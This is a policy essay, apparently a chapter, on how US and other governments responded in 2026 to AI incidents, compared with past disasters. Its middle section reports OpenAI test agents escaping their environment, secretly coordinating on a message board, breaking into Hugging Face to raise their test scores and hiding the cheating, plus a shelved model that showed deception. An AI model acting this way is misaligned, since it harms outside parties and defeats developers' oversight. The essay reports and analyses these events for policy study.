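Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that several steps together created it, though no single one did. Officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use a model. As hypothetical abuses, he suggests that a president could let one party's national committee use a new model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back a company that competes with one his family had invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened.

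Some people on the right agree about the licensing. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, says in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the events of June confirmed his view that the "voluntary" order set up compulsory pre-approval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

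The withdrawal did not legally contradict the June order, though Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The order's clause on licensing limits only what that section authorises, and another clause leaves agencies' existing powers alone. Conner's practical argument is better: once Anthropic had apparently refused a request and then been forced to withdraw both models, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to the next request.

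The new system gives companies less protection than ordinary licensing does. Under the 1938 drug law, a company knew what it had to submit and could start selling if officials did not object in time. No AI developer has a published standard or a deadline of that kind.

### What is known about the framework

The administration finished the framework at the start of August and told a handful of companies that it would not publish it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes parts of it, based on accounts from people briefed on the White House meetings. The framework applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone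 can download, although these may have similar abilities and include many of the best Chinese models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Semafor reports that some in the industry worry that firms not in the briefings may stay away because they know too little about the framework.

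On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government offices for the text, the list of participating companies and the legal basis, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared in Lawfare. It lists what outsiders still could not tell, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Sharing had already become an issue in September, when the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before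 its launch. By 11 October the White House had reversed the decision, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cites The Telegraph.

### The five questions

| Question | The withdrawal of June 2026 | The review of new models since then |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a ready proposal? | No, only an existing power that officials had never used this way | Yes, the plan in the June order |
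| How fast was the response, and who wrote it? | Days; the Commerce Department, without an interagency review | Two months; the White House and security agencies, in talks with companies |
| Did it address the cause? | Only briefly, and for one company's models | Partly, by testing closed models before release; open models are exempt |
| What did it cost? | 18 days without the models, including for people who used them to defend computer systems | Short delays so far, and secret rules for an entire industry |
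| What was left in December 2026? | No controls on these models, but a precedent | The framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October |

The withdrawal was probably broader than it needed to be, but the public can't judge whether it was an overreaction because the government has kept secret the evidence of how serious the danger was. The episode also doesn't look much like regulatory capture. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had insisted on a voluntary order because he thought licensing would favour the biggest companies. A warning from Amazon, a rival, did set off the withdrawal, but nobody has shown that Amazon gained from it.

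The episode most resembles a mild illiberal response. Officials took control of the release of a widely used technology without a vote in Congress, and they apply rules that the public cannot read. That goes beyond what the danger required, because they could have kept the hacking tests classified and still published the criteria, the deadlines and a way to appeal. Testing models before release is a sensible policy, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe ones under a fair process set by statute. Congress could still turn this into sensible regulation by passing such a law.

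The June decision is also evidence that governments can act on AI before people die. But officials were responding to the risk of cyberattacks and foreign espionage, which security agencies already existed to handle, so the decision is weaker evidence that they would act as quickly on a warning that an AI system might escape its developers' control.

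## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the response to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to do long tasks on its own. The break-in injured nobody, and OpenAI called it a warning shot, so it is the nearest thing so far to a test of whether a limited failure will lead to good regulation. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response. The main federal result was a one-page voluntary agreement signed by six companies. Politicians had reacted more to what AI researchers said in September than to what the agents did in July.

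### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told a Senate subcommittee that the company had launched about 10,000 agents for the test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but he said some 1,200 of them got onto a common message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, he said (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

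The agents broke into Hugging Face to improve their test scores. They had inferred that it might hold material related to the test, and they took information that helped them. Painter said they also spent days trying to hide their cheating, and that the attack was an offshoot of this larger effort.

Booth (2026) writes in the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Observers told the magazine that this was the first real case of an AI system acting outside its developers' control, which researchers had long feared.

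OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Muncaster (2026) reports in Infosecurity Magazine that agents running on the same internal model had found a way to communicate in May. While dealing with a security problem on 5 July, OpenAI's staff cleared the agents' message board without knowing it existed. Within days the agents had another. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from test environments before, and that the company always tried to patch the holes. This is close to the pattern Gwern Branwen described, in which an organisation gets used to small failures because nothing bad follows.

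Few people dismissed the event as a minor bug, though Gwern had expected them to. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told senators, "These are our warning shots."

People disagreed about what the break-in was a warning about. Hobbhahn worries that if developers cannot contain today's models, they will do worse with stronger ones. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, blamed the people who designed the experiment and kept it running. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit security in nuclear plants, told TIME that the test environment was never truly sealed, because it was connected to a service for downloading software. Hobbhahn's view supports limits on what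 companies may build, while the other two views support ordinary security rules for AI laboratories.

### A timeline of the response

- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated attack, which it had already reported to the police. On 20 July OpenAI revealed that it had shut down a different internal system after it escaped its test environment, and on 21 July it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.
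- 5 August: Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".
- 24 August: Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for new language on containing AI in a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a detailed report, and METR published an independent one.
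- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees of the company agreed with him in public.
- 9 September: Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI a letter opening an investigation.
- 14 September: President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown.
- 28 September: Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.
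- 29 September: six companies signed the White House's accord on AI safety, and a legal group sued OpenAI over the break-in.
- 30 September: Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear.
- 15 October: the White House's AI task force adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.
- 9 November: France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.
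- 16 November: California sued OpenAI.
- 23 and 30 November: the UN Secretary-General and then the British prime minister called for international agreements on AI.
- 3 December: the White House published the first deadlines under its accord.

### Whether the break-in or the insiders moved Congress

Congress did very little in the seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. The clearest response came from Subramanyam. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he was adding to an existing bill. Congress spends most of August in recess, which explains some of the inaction.

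Members of Congress reacted within days of Coxon's post. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traces the alarm to him and to the Anthropic employees who backed him. Coxon had given up his shares in Anthropic to speak, which made it hard to accuse him of advertising its product. By 11 September, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee.

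Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was one of the employees who backed him. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

The sequence supports David Krueger's view that a well-publicised statement can wake people up without a disaster, but the effects of the warnings are hard to separate from those of the break-in. Coxon posted thirteen days after METR's report, when the break-in was still news. According to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), Hawley cited both the break-in and the warnings in his letter, and used the insiders' posts to ask what would happen if agents attacked banks or utilities. The break-in was the main example at his hearing.

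A rough comparison is May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, though no incident like the July one had happened. A group of senators from both parties then spent months studying AI and recommended at least $32 billion in spending over three years. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says there was little follow-up. In 2026 there was an incident as well as a statement, and legislators got as far as writing detailed bills. AI had also become far more powerful and more widely used by then, so the break-in may not be what made the difference. I think the insiders' warnings made the issue seem urgent, and the agents' break-in gave a concrete example of the danger.

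The break-in has not met the standard that Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified at the hearing, set in 2020, because most of the doubters who run the federal government remain unconvinced.

### Why Congress did not vote

In John Kingdon's terms, the problem was widely recognised by mid-September and there was no shortage of proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several:

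- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have made large developers publish safety frameworks and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.
- Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers that included loss of control.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch".
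- John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but had not released it.

Senate negotiators also had a draft bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

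None of these bills had enough support to pass. The plan to override state laws put off some Democrats and safety advocates, while many Republicans wanted the industry to take the lead. On 11 September, Solender wrote that the House had four working days left before the November elections. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window to act before the elections was "essentially shut". By 29 September the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

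President Trump was the larger obstacle. He called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June supports that claim. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

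At the Senate hearing, Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Gallego doubted this, asking why a government that censors the internet so heavily would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy. If he is right, Beijing has domestic reasons to control AI agents, but Chinese developers still might not match an American pause.

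In 2026 Congress had at least five proposals and a president who opposed regulation, whereas after the drug poisonings of 1937 it had one main bill and a president willing to sign it.

### The White House accord

Johnson announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page text that calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

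The accord at first had no deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

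The obvious precedent for the accord is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own inspection body, although the institute was backed by a federal regulator and the accord is not. But the June withdrawal showed the companies that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market, and fear of another such order may do more than the accord's text to make them keep their promises.

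By mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Musk were all asking for more government oversight and Trump was refusing it, so it would be unfair to call the accord simple regulatory capture. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### What the companies did

The companies changed more than the law did, as Hubinger and Rohin Shah had predicted in 2022. The most expensive example is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These problems are similar to what went wrong in July. The pause was short, and OpenAI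 released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. In November the company gave four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, a standing role in assessing its work. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), says the organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

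These are real changes, but the company could reverse any of them next year. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Hawley accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its August report and giving the independent investigators too little to work with. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published what it learned.

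### State laws that were already under way

Three states have laws on frontier models, and all three had started work on them before anyone knew about the break-in. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

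Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The state's legislature normally finishes its regular session at the end of May, so it had almost certainly passed the bill before the agents attacked anyone. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

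None of the reporting rules would have forced OpenAI to disclose the break-in. Booth says the California and New York laws cover an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told TIME that only the most grievous incidents will meet that threshold. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version New York's legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that OpenAI, the investment firm a16z and others lobbied to weaken it before the governor signed. Bores is defending his own bill, but the change in the text is on record, and it looks like regulatory capture before the disaster.

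Holly Elmore feared that nobody would establish the cause of an AI disaster until the public had lost interest. The cause of this incident came out after five days because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A company with a worse incident would have stronger reasons to keep quiet, and could legally do so if the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

### The three bills of December

In the first week of December, members of Congress proposed much stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Less than three months earlier, in September, the main bills would have overridden state laws.

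Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and his co-authors consider far too long. However, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

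The SAFE draft fits the July failure best. The agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so neither a licence for public release nor the White House's existing scheme for testing models before release would have covered it. Rules on internal use would have applied, and Hugging Face would have had a clear claim for damages.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
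| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, in force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary |
| Paris Call | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |

Every binding measure in the table predates the public response to the break-in. The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, and many of them said in September that they would take up AI in 2027, though Trump can veto what they pass.

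### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. It alleges that the company broke the state's law on unauthorised access to computers, and wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not asking for money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit but acknowledges that the breach was serious.

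California followed with its own suit on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown who testified at the September hearing, said that existing laws on negligence, product liability and unfair business practices may cover such cases. But he told Tech Policy Press that he expected a lot of confusing case law and would prefer a clearer statute. Criminal laws fit badly because they usually depend on what a person intended. He suggested strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which means the company would pay for the harm whether or not it was careless. Hawley expressed the same idea as "if you break it, you pay for it."

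The suits are so far the only response that could bind OpenAI without new legislation. California has to prove its case in public, and OpenAI can respond, which is more protection than Anthropic got from the Commerce Department in June. But a ruling would settle only one dispute and might take years.

### Paris, London and the United Nations

Governments outside the United States have mostly made declarations. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

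Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

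Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted a binding convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Paris Call's promise to share alerts, which came in under four months but is not binding and does not include the country where the break-in started. AI also has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

It is also unclear how much the break-in influenced these calls. Burnham stressed a different danger, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which was closer to the theme of the September warnings.

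### What the polls can show

Most Americans want AI regulated more. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was moving "too fast". Navigator, a polling project run by progressive groups, found 66% in favour of more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

These polls are weak evidence of the break-in's effect on public opinion. The AP-NORC figure is a single reading, so it cannot show a change. Navigator's comparison shows a rise of six points, which is probably real, since chance alone could produce a gap of roughly four points if each of its polls had about 1,000 respondents. But the comparison starts seven months before the break-in, and much else happened in between, including Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model in April, the June withdrawal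 and a year of worry about jobs. Support was already at 60% before any of this, and the break-in can have added a few points at most.

A better test would use a survey that was under way on 21 July and compare people interviewed just before OpenAI's admission with people interviewed just after. Frey and Kirk studied mass shootings this way and found a party split, which suggests that a national average could hide a similar split over AI.

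### Panic, or too little

People who call the reaction panic are mostly talking about the September warnings. Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. A senior House Democrat anonymously told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of whoever makes them. Moran, the Republican who co-sponsored the kill-switch bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Some Republicans thought Trump had gone too far. Senator Thom Tillis objected to the word "hoax", though he too wanted regulation to begin with the industry.

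Nobody seriously disputes that the break-in happened. None of this is an argument that the government overreacted to it, and that would be hard to argue because the government has imposed almost nothing. The charge of overreaction would be stronger against Sanders's proposed ban, which is far from passing.

Those who think the response was too weak have better evidence. Max Stier, head of the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, told the Associated Press that political leaders did not seem to understand the crisis and that delay would prove "very costly". In September Beyer led a bipartisan group of House members demanding urgent action under the slogan "We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike" (Common Dreams, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, was more resigned, saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

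Warner's remark suggests that for many legislators July was not such a moment. Nate Soares predicted in 2022 that warning shots would not change much, and so far he has been closer to right about Congress than his critics were. His critics have been more accurate about companies, though the companies have not stopped building stronger models, as Soares would probably point out.

### The five questions

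| Question | The White House accord | The bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a ready proposal? | No, officials and companies agreed a one-page text in about two weeks | Yes, several, but none with enough backers |
| How fast was the response, and who wrote it? | Ten weeks after OpenAI's admission and three weeks after Coxon's post; the White House, with six companies | The strongest appeared after more than four months; mostly Democrats, with a few Republicans |
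| Did it address the cause? | Partly, through internal controls and auditors, with no set standard for either | The SAFE draft would, by covering models that companies use only internally |
| What did it cost? | Very little | Nothing yet |
| What was left in December 2026? | Voluntary pledges, with the first due on 31 December | Three proposals that lapse in January unless sponsors reintroduce them |

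So far the break-in has led to no lasting change at the federal level. Nothing the government did afterward was illiberal or an overreaction, and the clearest sign of regulatory capture is New York's reporting rule, which was weakened before the break-in. This could change quickly, as it did in June 2002, when the Senate's auditing bill looked dead until the news about WorldCom broke. Anyone who wants to regulate AI after the next incident will have better drafts to work from than existed in July.

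## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The thirteen responses below cover the disasters and scares described so far. Where ten years have not yet passed, the last column shows the situation in December 2026.

| Response | Ready proposal? | Speed and authors | Addressed the cause? | Cost | What was left ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 | Yes, without the key section | 8 months; FDA officials and Congress | Yes | Apparently little | All of it |
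| US drug law, 1962 | Yes, but about prices | 3 months; Kefauver's side and the FDA | Partly | Fewer and later drugs | All of it |
| Nuclear operating and reporting rules, 1979 and 1986 | Partly | 5 to 9 months; industry and government experts | Yes | Delays to American plants | Nearly all |
| German reactor closures, 2011 | Yes | Under 4 months; a government facing elections | No | €3 billion to €8 billion a year | Nearly all |
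| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Yes, largely | 8 months; Senate Democrats | Mostly | Heavy for small companies | Almost all |
| Dodd-Frank, 2010 | Partly | 22 months; Treasury, Congress, agencies | Mostly | Large, no agreed total | A weakened version |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Yes, powers Congress had refused | 45 days; Justice Department | Partly | Privacy | Nearly all |
| New Zealand gun ban, 2019 | In outline | 26 days; the government | Yes, for the weapons | About NZ$100 million | Still in force |
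| US state limits on health officials, from 2021 | Yes | About a year; state legislators | No | Weaker outbreak responses | Most of them |
| Amended health regulations and Pandemic Agreement | Partly | 4 to 5 years; diplomats | Partly | Little so far | The regulations; an unsigned treaty |
| US ban on funding risky virus research, 2026 | Yes | 6 years; White House and agencies | Only if a laboratory was the source | Some useful research | In force but easy to revoke |
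| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, 2026 | No | Days; Commerce Department | Briefly | 18 days without the models | A precedent |
| White House accord on AI, 2026 | No | 10 weeks; officials and six companies | Partly | Very little | Voluntary pledges |

How quickly a law passes is a poor guide to its quality. New Zealand's gun ban took 26 days and was sensible, while the PATRIOT Act took 45 and was largely illiberal. The virus research ban took six years, and scientists still dispute which experiments it covers. How long a law lasts is no better a guide, since Germany's closures and most of the PATRIOT Act proved as durable as the drug laws. A legislature that passes an imperfect law in a crisis may never fix it.

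### Six possible explanations

The cases differ in whether a proposal was ready before the disaster. Congress had been arguing over a drug bill for four years when the Elixir deaths began, and it passed a better version within months. After Three Mile Island, most of the new rules came out of the investigations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not need a bill because it already had the power to issue rules. In September 2026 Congress had at least five AI bills and passed none of them, because none had enough backers.

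The cases differ in how clear the cause was, but a clear cause did not always lead to a well-targeted response. Investigators settled the cause of the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths within days, while the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. The cause of the Fukushima accident was also clear, but Germany responded by closing reactors that faced no significant tsunami risk.

After Chernobyl, governments on both sides of the Cold War could negotiate through an agency they trusted, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sarbanes-Oxley did not depend on a trusted agency. Auditors had failed to police themselves, so Congress created a new board. Having a trusted agency also did not guarantee binding rules, since the atomic agency got only a non-binding plan after Fukushima.

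**Party polarisation** explains a good deal about the response to the pandemic and about American gun laws, where shootings led Republican legislatures to loosen controls. But it did not stop Dodd-Frank, which passed almost entirely along party lines. Agreement between the parties does not guarantee careful scrutiny. Only one senator voted against the PATRIOT Act, which few members of Congress had time to read.

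**An organised industry.** Banks could not stop Dodd-Frank, but they later got most of its swaps rule repealed. The accounting firms were also well organised, but they lost badly once WorldCom's fraud came out. In 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies asked for more government oversight and got a voluntary accord.

The cases differ in who paid. Companies paid most of the direct cost of the drug laws, while pandemic preparedness needs public money every year and mostly did not get it. Yet the German public paid billions for the reactor closures and still supported them. Voters there could not tell which deaths the extra coal smoke caused. Small companies knew exactly what Sarbanes-Oxley cost them, and they won relief from it.

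Governments seem to move fast when they have either a draft law that already has supporters or an agency that can act without new legislation, and their responses seem to last when the people who bear the burden don't notice it. The quality of a response depends more on whether somebody changes the draft to fit the disaster, as reformers did in 1938 and the Justice Department mostly did not in 2001.

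### How alarm spreads

Some overreactions start with ordinary people behaving fairly reasonably. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) explains how this can happen, starting from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples.

After a striking event, a few people say they are alarmed. Others, who know little about the subject, take the alarm as evidence and repeat it, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Some people have doubts but keep quiet, or even join in, because doubting looks callous, which is a reputational cascade. Everyone else then hears more stories of danger and fewer reasons for calm, so the danger seems more likely. Eventually politicians face a demand they cannot safely refuse. Kuran and Sunstein call the whole process an availability cascade, and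 they call the activists, officials or companies who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

Their main example is Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, then sold the site to the school board for $1. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and tests later found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency saw no threat to health. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door organising protests and urged her neighbours to report every symptom. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

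In 1980 somebody leaked a government study that had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists later rejected the study, but the *New York Times* had put it on the front page, and President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

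Kuran and Sunstein's view that Love Canal had never been proven to put anyone at significant risk now looks too confident. Later studies by New York's health department found no overall excess of cancer, but somewhat more premature births and birth defects than expected among residents' children.

Another of the article's examples is Alar, a chemical used on apples. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that it would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the claim, parents stopped buying apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA's first estimate was one in 111,000, which it later lowered to one in 250,000.

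When TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996 and killed 230 people, rumours of terrorism led to new airport security measures costing taxpayers about $400 million a year. Investigators eventually blamed a fuel tank. Kuran and Sunstein doubted that the measures would save any lives and thought they might lead travellers to drive instead, which is more dangerous. The danger of terrorism was still real, since terrorists hijacked four airliners in 2001.

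In a cascade, fear spreads from person to person. If millions of people instead watch the same attack and each becomes afraid independently, correcting rumours will not calm them. Most of the reaction to the attacks of September 2001 was probably of this second kind.

Kuran and Sunstein also describe "local" cascades, which stay within a group of people who share a region or a political aim. These may help explain why Democrats and Republicans drew such different conclusions from the pandemic. The response to Jacob Coxon's warning about AI in September 2026 shows some signs of a local cascade. A senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously, while the Republican president called the whole issue a hoax. But several of the people who backed Coxon worked at Anthropic and had information of their own, so they were not simply copying him.

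### Why low odds do not reassure people

A cascade can make people overestimate how likely a danger is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a different problem, in which people who are frightened enough stop paying much attention to how likely the danger is.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something bad. When the bad outcome was losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18, roughly in line with the odds. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10.

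Sunstein ran a similar experiment, asking 83 University of Chicago law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others, and some in each group read a gruesome description of the cancer. The tenfold higher risk raised the average offer from about $71 to $194 (173%) with the plain description and from $133 to $241 (81%) with the gruesome one. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that horror makes people less sensitive to the odds. It is better evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities in general, since a risk ten times as high only doubled the average offer.

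All of these payments were imaginary, and Sunstein expects people to be more careful when they have to give something up. Still, the results fit what happens after disasters. In one study, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against death from any cause, including terrorism. In others, people felt much more threatened by radiation from nuclear waste than by an equal risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses naturally. An official who says another accident is extremely unlikely may therefore reassure almost nobody.

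The same habit makes people complacent before a disaster. They tend to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and to treat any risk below a certain level as zero. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade.

Sunstein's argument applies only to dangers whose probability somebody can estimate. Where nobody can, he allows that focusing on the worst case may be reasonable. This limit matters for AI because Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, while others think it is negligible. Anyone who dismisses such fears as probability neglect first has to show that the probability is low.

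### Overreaction as a deliberate choice

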